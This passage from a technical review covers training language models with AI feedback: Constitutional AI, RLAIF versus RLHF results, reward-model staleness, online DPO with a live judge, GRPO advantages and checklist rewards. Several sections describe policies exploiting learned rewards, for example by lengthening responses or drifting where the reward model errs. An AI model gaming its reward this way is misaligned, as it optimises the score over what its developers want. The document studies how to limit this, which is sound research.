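The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. People had written 42,496 of these 182,831 prompts, and a language model had written the rest. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and, to keep it helpful, on the original assistant's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts. This supervised stage prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally.

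The fine-tuned model next wrote two responses to each of the 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate language model chose the less harmful one, which gave one AI label per prompt. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one reward model on the combined data, about 57% of which came from AI. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on the earlier prompts and another 965,442 that a language model had written.

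The model that wrote the response pairs was therefore also the starting policy. Bai and colleagues suspected this would help, because the policy's early responses would resemble those in the reward model's training data. They didn't compare this arrangement with another.

Crowdworkers evaluated the models by conversing with two at a time and choosing the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. Only differences between scores have meaning, and on the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

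The models trained on AI labels scored clearly higher for harmlessness than the supervised model they started from. They also scored higher than the models trained entirely on human feedback, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering and its labels were clamped, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

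These scores don't show that AI labels are better than human ones. The policies trained on human feedback started from a plain pretrained model, without the supervised stage. Their harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which crowdworkers were simply asked to choose the more harmless response, so the labels probably rewarded evasion. In the new tests, crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The model trained on human labels for both qualities lost harmlessness points late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. But that model kept improving, as did the models trained on AI labels, when another model scored harmfulness on an absolute scale from 0 to 4.

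The experiment is better evidence that AI labels are easier to update. When the researchers changed their minds about evasive answers, the human labels still reflected the old instructions. With an AI judge, they could rewrite a few principles and relabel everything.

### The same pairs, labelled by people or by a model

Lee and colleagues came much closer to changing only the labels. They took public datasets of response pairs that people had already compared, and had the large PaLM 2 label the same pairs. The summary dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, and the helpful and harmless dialogue datasets had more than 40,000 each. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then used each reward model to train an extra-small PaLM 2 policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and a KL penalty.

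Human raters compared the trained policies with each other and with the supervised baseline. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many pairs were equally safe. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback and 132 for the baseline, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would have been at equal length.

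| Human evaluation | As measured | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
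| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses, baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses, human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses, AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Neither kind of feedback had a statistically significant advantage on summaries or helpful dialogue, but AI feedback was significantly better on harmless dialogue. Summary length explains more than half of the apparent gain over the baseline on summaries, but it affected both kinds of feedback about equally.

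That last result is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels less often than those trained on human labels did, at 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue and 69.7% against 72.1% on harmless dialogue. This test favours the reward models trained on human labels, because their training data comes from the same source as the held-out labels. It also uses responses from the dataset, whereas during reinforcement learning a reward model has to rank the policy's own responses. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only dependable way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the outcome.

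Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A policy trained on both beat the baseline on summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same experiment, and the difference was not significant.

AI judgement also played a part in selecting the human-feedback policies. For every policy, Lee and colleagues picked four saved versions with high rewards, then chose among them using a language model's comparisons and their own reading of a dozen examples. This probably matters little for the comparison, since they used the same procedure for the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies, but neither result comes simply from training against the reward model to the end.

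### A judge the same size as the policy

RLAIF might work only because a large judge passes on abilities that the small policy lacks. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with an extra-small PaLM 2, the same size as the policy. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons. With the large judge the figure was 71%, but the difference was not significant, and both figures fell to 59% after correction for length.

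The small judge's labels worked well even though they matched human ones only 62.7% of the time. The flipping model of random error partly explains why. If 37.3% of labels were wrong at random, the average label would still favour the better response, but the signal on a close pair would shrink to about a quarter. Reaching the same certainty would then take about 16 times as many labels. By that estimate, 92,000 noisy comparisons would be as informative as roughly 6,000 clean ones, which could be enough for a task as narrow as summarising Reddit posts.

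The reward model trained on the small judge's labels agreed with held-out human labels 66.4% of the time, more often than the judge's labels themselves did. This is consistent with random errors partly cancelling out in training. With the large judge, the reward model agreed less often than the labels did, 74.2% of the time compared with 78.0%. The labels and reward models were tested on different selections of pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

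The judge was a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow general instructions, while the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries, so the experiment does not quite show a model improving itself. The judge's labels also stayed fixed, unlike those in self-rewarding training.

### How a reward model becomes stale

Suppose a judge most prefers summaries of 100 words, and the starting policy writes summaries of 40 to 80 words. Other qualities being equal, the judge prefers the longer summary in every labelled pair because it is closer to 100 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes longer summaries, which the judge would also prefer at first. Above 100 words, the reward model still scores a 140-word summary higher than a 120-word one, but the judge would now prefer the shorter one. The measured reward keeps rising, and labelling more pairs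 of 40- to 80-word summaries would not correct the mistake.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this argument in general terms. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average loss of a reward model with weights $\phi$ on labelled pairs of responses from a policy $\pi$. Training on the starting policy's responses aims for the weights $\phi_0$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_0}$. After $t$ updates, the policy needs accurate scores for its current responses, and the best weights for those are the $\phi_t$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}$. By definition,

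$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi_0)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi_t).$$

The two sides are equal at the start, but generally not after the policy has changed. If the reward model can't represent the judge's preferences exactly, training fits it to the responses that were common in its training data at the expense of rarer ones. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would not close this gap. A real dataset is also finite, so it contains almost none of the responses that the starting policy rarely produced.

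Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy problem, where an action is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. Their reward model was a network with four hidden units. It ranked the starting policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward rose, then declined.

The problem is older than language-model training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose throughout training, while its actual game score collapsed.

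Some reward models are mismatched with the policy before reinforcement learning begins. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the response pairs came from public datasets and not from the policy. Bai and colleagues avoided this initial mismatch by starting training from the model that wrote the pairs, but their reward model could still become less reliable as the policy changed. In either case, the KL penalty slows the policy's drift but also limits how much the policy can improve.

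Engineers can't detect staleness from the reward alone, because the reward rises whether or not the scores are still accurate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that detection is difficult without labelled examples of the policy's current outputs. An AI judge can label these cheaply. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate of six cents per label, labelling 500 fresh pairs would cost $30 and would be enough to estimate the reward model's agreement with the judge to within about four percentage points. This check would not show whether the judge's labels are right.

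### Retraining the reward model and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on newly labelled pairs from the current policy, as Wolf and colleagues did between rounds. Bai and colleagues found this useful with human feedback and suggested that AI feedback could automate it entirely. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting new labels too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Errors can also build up over successive updates, and they become hard to correct once the policy stops writing varied responses, because the new pairs then contain no better alternative to label.

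New labels may not be the only way. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the policy has become twice as likely to write one response in a pair and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. In the toy problem, two such corrections brought the policy close to the best possible reward.

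They also tested the method on language models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano labelled pairs of summaries written by a model with about a billion parameters, and later judged the trained policies' summaries against reference summaries. Ordinary PPO won 57.0% of these comparisons. When the reward model was retrained twice during the run, the win rate was 70.4%.

The reweighting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues limited them and raised them to the power 0.001. The resulting weights can't exceed about 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore learns from almost the same data as the original.

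The method also makes the current policy the new reference model at each retraining, which lets the policy move further. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately, with a larger reward model in place of GPT-4.1 nano. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with a renewed reference model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The remaining four points are uncertain, because each method was run once and repeated runs elsewhere in the paper had standard deviations of about two to three points. Weakening the KL penalty did not match the full method, so renewing the reference model seems to do more than let the policy move further from its starting point.

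*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses throughout PPO training, and reports faster training and better generalisation than with a frozen reward model.

Retraining can add relatively little computing time. On eight A100 processors, Ackermann and colleagues needed 549 minutes for ordinary training and 653 for the version with two retrainings, which is 19% longer. Each retraining took 42 minutes, plus about 10 to calculate the weights. Generating responses for PPO, which both versions had to do, took most of the time.

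Replacing all 278,496 labelled pairs used for the first reward model with fresh ones would cost under $2,800 each time at Lambert's 2026 price for AI labels. The current policy would also have to write the new pairs. For a small model, the inconvenience of stopping, relabelling and restarting may therefore be a greater obstacle than the price. Lee and colleagues call this process time-consuming, which was one of their reasons for having the judge score responses directly.

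Ackermann and colleagues got higher scores when they retrained less often, training the policy on 100,000 samples between retrainings rather than 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because each retraining resets the second network that PPO uses to estimate its baseline, and that network's early estimates are poor.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026 training

Recent work still uses the two-stage method, particularly where no program can check the answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a policy to write stories. Several strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, vote on which of two stories is better, and the researchers keep only the pairs with high agreement. The researchers then train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgement, and train the policy against it with GRPO.

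*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes the second stage in a full modern pipeline. The developers scored the policy's responses with a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of collecting labels and training their own. The report is therefore evidence about training against frozen reward models, not about AI labels in particular. The developers chose this method over DPO because they wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses.

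Reinforcement learning against the reward model was the last of eight stages. Most earlier stages rewarded results that a program could check, such as whether code passed its tests. The developers put the reward model at the end because a learned reward is easier to exploit, and the policy has less time to exploit it in the final stage. They also subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong responses.

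The stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the developers monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. With one set of varied and complex prompts, the reward rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The developers concluded that the reward model could not consistently score responses to these prompts. Generating fresh responses did not help, because the scores were unreliable from the start. The final run used 75,815 simpler prompts from an older dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For instructions with many conditions, the developers had used a different reward in an earlier stage, in which programs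 checked the mechanical conditions and a language model judged the rest during training.

Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3 instead uses its AI preference labels in DPO, before reinforcement learning begins. These few published recipes don't show how common AI-labelled reward models are among the largest developers, but they do show that a reward model is now one source of reward among several, and that developers may use it only on prompts it can score reliably.

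## Online training with a judge that scores every response

Engineers can also drop the reward model and have the judge score the policy's responses during training. This removes the reward model's staleness but not the judge's own errors. In the earlier example, the judge scores summaries highest at 100 words, but its reward model learned that longer is always better. When the judge scores the responses directly, the policy settles near 100 words, even if readers prefer 70.

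### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. The prompt describes the judge as an expert rater, shows it one response and asks for a score from 1 to 10. As with preference labels, the trainer reads the judge's rescaled probabilities for the possible answers. It then takes the mean score:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

A final step rescales $s$ to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, the mean is $1.2+3.5+2.4=7.1$. A linear rescaling sends 1 to −1 and 10 to 1, so the reward is $2\times(7.1-1)/9-1=0.36$. Another response might get probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same scores, for a mean of 6.9 and a reward of 0.31. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a trainer who used only that score would give them the same reward.

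In standard RLAIF, Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the KL divergence a weight of 0.05. If they kept those weights here, one more point on the ten-point scale would offset the penalty for about 4.2 nats of divergence, enough to make a typical response nearly 70 times as likely as under the starting model. Even modest differences in score can therefore move the policy far from the starting model.

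The judge was the extra-small PaLM 2, chosen to save computation, and the policy was the same size. Human raters preferred the policy's summaries to those from the supervised baseline 74% of the time. The fairest comparison is with same-size RLAIF, in which the same judge labelled pairs of summaries to train a reward model. The same-size RLAIF policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, and raters preferred direct RLAIF to it 60% of the time. After correcting for length, direct RLAIF's win rate falls from 74% to 65% against the baseline and from 60% to 56% against same-size RLAIF.

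On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. In this experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the policy improved without help from a stronger model. The judge stayed frozen during training, which avoids the drift that can occur when the judge changes along with the policy.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage over same-size RLAIF. A reward model may lose information when it learns to copy the judge, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes. The experiment can't separate these effects or rule out a third. The reward model learned from the extra-small judge's pairwise comparisons, which had a strong position bias that can't occur when the judge sees one response at a time. Some of the gain may therefore come from scoring responses individually, and a reward model trained on the judge's 1–10 scores might have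 shared that gain.

### Online DPO with a live judge

Guo and colleagues tested the same idea with DPO instead of a policy gradient. They started from an extra-small PaLM 2 fine-tuned with supervised learning, took prompts from the Reddit and dialogue datasets that Lee and colleagues also used, and used the large PaLM 2 as the judge.

Each update uses a batch of 128 prompts, with two fresh responses to each. The judge compares the two responses in both orders without writing out its reasons. The trainer then takes one step on the DPO loss, with $\beta=0.1$ and the fine-tuned starting model as the reference model.

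The gradient step ignores the policy's own influence on which pairs it learns from. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the DPO loss on a pair, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the policy writes that pair. The exact gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\ell_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta].$$

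Guo and colleagues keep only the first term by placing a stop-gradient on the sampling and the judging, which treats them as constants. The omitted term probably isn't useful, because it would lower the loss by making the policy less likely to write pairs of responses that it orders wrongly, and a policy can do that without writing better responses.

For the main evaluation, three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the policy with the highest average score won. The table also includes IPO and SLiC, two other losses for training directly on preference pairs.

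| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

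Raters also compared summaries from four policies at once, trained with online DPO, offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF. They picked online DPO's summary 58% of the time and none of the others more than 7% of the time. The rest were ties. Online DPO's summaries were noticeably longer, and raters may have preferred them for their length. But when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, online DPO's still had the highest quality scores.

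### How much of the gain comes from being online

The offline baseline used human labels on pairs of responses collected in advance, while online DPO used PaLM 2's labels on pairs the policy generated itself. The two runs therefore differed in who labelled the pairs, who wrote the responses and when the labels were made, so the 63.7% to 7.7% result can't show which difference mattered. An offline run on the old pairs, relabelled by the large PaLM 2, would have separated the effect of the labeller from the effects of the other two differences.

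Online DPO also used more labels, because it got new pairs at every update. In Gemini Pro's automatic ratings, offline DPO's summaries got sharply worse at around 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept improving and overtook them after 4,000. With batches of 128, 3,500 updates use 448,000 pairs. The human-labelled summary dataset has about 92,000, so if the offline run used all of it, the policy had seen each pair nearly five times when the decline began. Guo and colleagues chose the best saved version of each policy for the human evaluation, so the late decline doesn't explain those results, but a larger offline dataset might have made offline DPO's best version better.

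In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues reran online DPO with labels from the reward model they had trained for RLAIF instead of from the live judge. Each run used fresh responses from its own policy and the same loss, and the preferences originally came from the same large PaLM 2. In comparisons evaluated by Gemini Pro, the version with the reward model beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of the time against the version with the live judge.

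Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. That is plausible, but the reward model was probably also much smaller than the judge. They followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, in which every reward model was an extra-small PaLM 2. A small model could be a poor copy of a large judge from the first update, before the policy had changed much.

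Changing the judge's size gives the strongest evidence that the labeller matters. The table shows how often online DPO's summaries beat those of each of the other policies, again according to Gemini Pro.

| Opponent | Large judge | Small judge | Extra-small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 95% | 87% | 82% |
| Offline DPO, human labels | 82% | 47% | 36% |
| RLAIF, labels from the large judge | 82% | 52% | 41% |
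| RLHF | 87% | 64% | 50% |

Every column has the same opponents and the same online training procedure. Against offline DPO, the result depends on the size of the judge. Online DPO clearly won when trained with the large judge and clearly lost when trained with the extra-small one, so fresh responses alone weren't enough to beat offline DPO.

Human raters saw a smaller deficit, giving the policy with the extra-small judge an average quality of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. If that judge's labels were as poor as in Lee and colleagues' tests, something else about the online setup must have compensated for them, since the policy scored about as well as one trained on human labels. Possible explanations include the fresh responses and the much larger supply of labels. Gemini Pro agreed with human labels on 69% of summary pairs, so the raters deserve more weight when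 the two disagree about a small difference.

### A weaker judge and a different prompt

Guo and colleagues tested whether a judge can improve a policy stronger than itself. If it can't, online training will run out of judges as models get better. They trained the small PaLM 2 on helpful dialogue with the extra-small PaLM 2 as its judge. The trained policy beat its supervised baseline in 77% of comparisons and offline DPO in 59%. With the large PaLM 2 as judge, the figures were 92% and 89%.

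Guo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that recognising the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. A judge that can't write a good answer may still be able to pick the better of the policy's two attempts. As a policy improves, its two attempts become harder to tell apart, which limits how much the judge can help. Their experiment used only small policies and didn't reach this limit.

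A live judge is also easier to redirect than a reward model, because a change of goal requires a new prompt rather than new labels and a new reward model. The policy still has to be trained again. Guo and colleagues trained three policies for helpful dialogue, each with a different judge prompt. For the first, they asked the judge for the more helpful response. For the second, they added an instruction to prefer the shorter response when quality was similar. For the third, they asked for the most helpful and shortest response.

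The average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and about 40, so the judge's prompt gave real control over length. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, though even the shortest responses scored slightly higher than the supervised baseline's 3.19. They also used the judge's prompt to stop the policy from writing an imaginary user's thanks after its own answer, by telling the judge to count this against a response.

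People could hardly score every response during online training. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples. At a dollar per label, human scoring would cost about a quarter of a million dollars, and training would have to wait while people labelled each batch.

### Judge scores within a group

Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the baseline for their policy gradient. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need this network because its baseline is the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

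Suppose a judge gives four responses scores of 7, 6, 6 and 3. The baseline is the mean score, 5.5. Subtracting it from each score gives advantages of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, so the lowest-scoring response gets the largest weight.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

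where $G$ is the number of responses. In the example the standard deviation is 1.5, which gives advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the result depends on which definition of the standard deviation the software uses. Dividing the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ makes these four advantages 13% smaller.

Subtracting the group's mean score removes judge errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. If the judge scores every response two points too high, the advantages don't change. Errors that differ within the group remain. For example, a judge that adds a point for length raises the advantage of the long responses and lowers that of the short ones.

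Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the judge's scores. Suppose another prompt's responses get 7, 7, 7 and 6. The last response's advantage before division is −0.75, but the standard deviation is only 0.43, so its final advantage is −1.73. This response gets a slightly stronger push than the one that scored 3 in the earlier group, even though its one-point difference from the others may be an accident of judging. Lambert describes how the division gives extra weight to groups with little variation, and a 2025 proposal to leave it out. The drawback of leaving it out is that, when answers are either right or wrong, hard questions that only a few responses get right receive less weight.

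GRPO can also favour long responses even when the judge does not. The original formula averages over the tokens in each response, so an advantage of −2.5 contributes −0.025 per token in a 100-token response but only about −0.006 in a 400-token one. Long bad responses are therefore penalised less per token than short bad ones. *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying and correcting a bias towards longer responses. A judge that gives higher scores to long answers would add to this bias.

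If every response to a prompt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Ties are common when a judge gives whole numbers. Direct RLAIF breaks most of them by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. But when the resulting scores are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation turns differences of a few hundredths of a point into advantages as large as those from much wider gaps.

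Comparing responses in pairs is another way to break ties, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) builds its rewards from such comparisons. Under a simple rule that rewards each response with the share of comparisons it wins, counting a tie as half a win, responses that would have scored 7, 6, 6 and 3 get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The advantages are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. These rewards no longer show that the last response was much worse than the others, but pairwise comparison could separate two responses that would both have scored 7.

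### Checklist rewards

A judge asked for a single score from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the judge a checklist for each prompt, which most of the literature calls a rubric.

A stronger model, o3-mini or GPT-4o, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually near the lower end, using a reference answer as a guide. It marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning these into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

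$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10.

One of their medical questions shows how the explicit sum can go wrong. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The checklist has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

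Suppose a response applies the formula correctly, shows its steps, uses the patient's data and interprets the test result, but then dangerously recommends the full 780 units. It earns $1.0+0.7+0.7+0.3=2.7$, or a reward of 0.51, despite omitting the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about overcorrection. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing the checklists that a response without an essential item is invalid, but the reward formula doesn't enforce this.

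They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 updates, sampling 16 responses to each prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The implicit version did best overall. It beat training on a plain 1–10 score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Using one list of general criteria for all prompts worked less well than using a separate checklist for each.

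A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It shows where the gain comes from.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge sees only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a model-written checklist, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
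| Judge sees the physicians' checklist | 34.8% |
| Judge sees a model-written checklist, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over the plain score. Turning that answer into a checklist adds another 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest checklist method significantly surpassed the reference answer, but it did so by only 0.3 points. HealthBench also suits the method because it grades with checklists, and GPT-4o-mini served as both the training judge and the grader in the main experiments. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because each question has a known answer.

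Checklists seem to reduce the dependence on a large judge that Guo and colleagues found. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four judges, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With checklists, the trained models scored between 25.0% and 27.9%. The 7-billion-parameter judge produced a score of 26.7% with checklists, but only 22.0% when it gave each response a plain score. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the benefit almost disappeared, at 25.0% with checklists and 24.9% with a plain score. A checklist moves some of the work from the judge to the model that writes the criteria, which processes each prompt once, before training.

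Other design choices had little effect. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing pitfalls in advance can't predict which mistakes the policy will make.

### Checklists that change during training

Criteria can also lose their effect as the policy improves. If all 16 responses to a prompt meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean.

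*RuACT* (2026) replaces part of such a criterion with finer ones. A model proposes these from the prompt and the original criterion, without seeing the responses. The judge then applies them to the current responses, and the trainer keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't. The new criteria share the weight of the old one, so the subject doesn't gain importance just by having more criteria. The finer criteria restore a difference between responses, but a criterion can separate responses without being important. Hiding the responses from the proposing model gives some protection, since it can't write a criterion to fit an accidental difference.

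*MetaRubric* (2026) revises both the wording and the weights of the criteria during training. On HealthBench-Hard, the baseline scored 8.83 and the full method scored 13.02. A new policy trained from the start with the final criteria and weights scored only 9.04, recovering 5% of the gain. On MMOral-OPG, a dental benchmark, the same test recovered 21% of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching the criteria to the policy's stage of training. A criterion written for the mistakes of a nearly finished policy may be of little use to a policy early in training that fails it on every attempt.

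Changing the checklist makes training harder to follow, because a rise in the average reward could mean that the policy has improved or that the criteria have become easier. *AMARIS* (2026) lets a language model edit one set of criteria and keeps another fixed, so that engineers can compare scores on the fixed set across the whole run. The editing instructions cap the total reward and discourage drastic changes while the policy is learning well.

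### Judges that reason and judges that learn

Gunjal and colleagues' judge gave its rating immediately, but a judge can also write a critique of the response first. Developers can train such a judge by rewarding verdicts that match human choices. However, the judge may reach a correct verdict through a bad argument, and that argument may lead to the wrong verdict on the policy's next responses. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore uses a limited number of human critiques to train the judge's arguments as well. It treats a judge's critique as unreliable if it scores 0.5 or lower, out of 1, for agreement with the core of the human argument. The researchers tested the judges on seven benchmarks and report better critiques and more accurate verdicts.

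Accuracy on such benchmarks is only indirect evidence about training, as Lee and colleagues' reward models showed. Reasoning also has a disadvantage for online scoring, because it makes ties within a group more likely. A written critique usually leaves the judge's score close to certain, so the average over possible scores is close to a whole number.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, with a judge that kept learning while the policy trained. According to Kimi's website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. Moonshot first taught it to judge using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt and compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria describe the general character Moonshot wants the assistant to have,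 some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and others were written by human annotators for particular kinds of instruction.

K2's update rule also compares each response with its group. Let $\bar r$ be the group's mean reward and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that wrote the responses. Training minimises the average of

$$\Big(r(x,y)-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

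where $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The expression is zero when the response's probability has changed by a factor of $\exp((r-\bar r)/\tau)$. This is nearly the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, with the previous policy as the reference model. With $\tau=1$ and scores of 7, 6, 6 and 3, the target for the best response would be 4.5 times its old probability, and for the worst about a twelfth.

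At the same time, Moonshot trains K2 on tasks whose answers a program can check, and uses the policy's latest responses to these tasks to update the critic. If the critic prefers a fluent but wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the program's check exposes the error. Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding training had no such outside correction during their rounds, and the meta-rewarding judge became strongly biased after the first round.

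The correction applies only to judgements that a program can check. For essays and advice, Moonshot relies on the critic's improvement carrying over from mathematics and code. Skills such as noticing a contradiction may carry over, but a critic can become very good at spotting wrong answers and still prefer essays that are too long. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, describes a more modest combination that trains the policy with checkable rewards on closed questions and checklist rewards on open ones. In the work it cites, the mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

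## Experiments that compare offline, semi-online and online training

Guo and colleagues' online runs beat their offline ones, but the runs differed in timing, in the source of the preference labels and in the source of the responses. Finding the cause of the gap requires experiments that change one of these and hold the others fixed. The main experiments of this kind all found a gap, but their results support different explanations for it. Most of them use a program, a reward model or a simulated "true" preference instead of a prompted AI judge.

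### Changing only the age of the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using DPO at several synchronisation intervals $s$. In the offline run, the starting model wrote all the responses and the same scorer ranked them as in the other DPO runs, so the difference between the runs could not come from another model's responses or labels. They also trained the model with GRPO at $s=1$.

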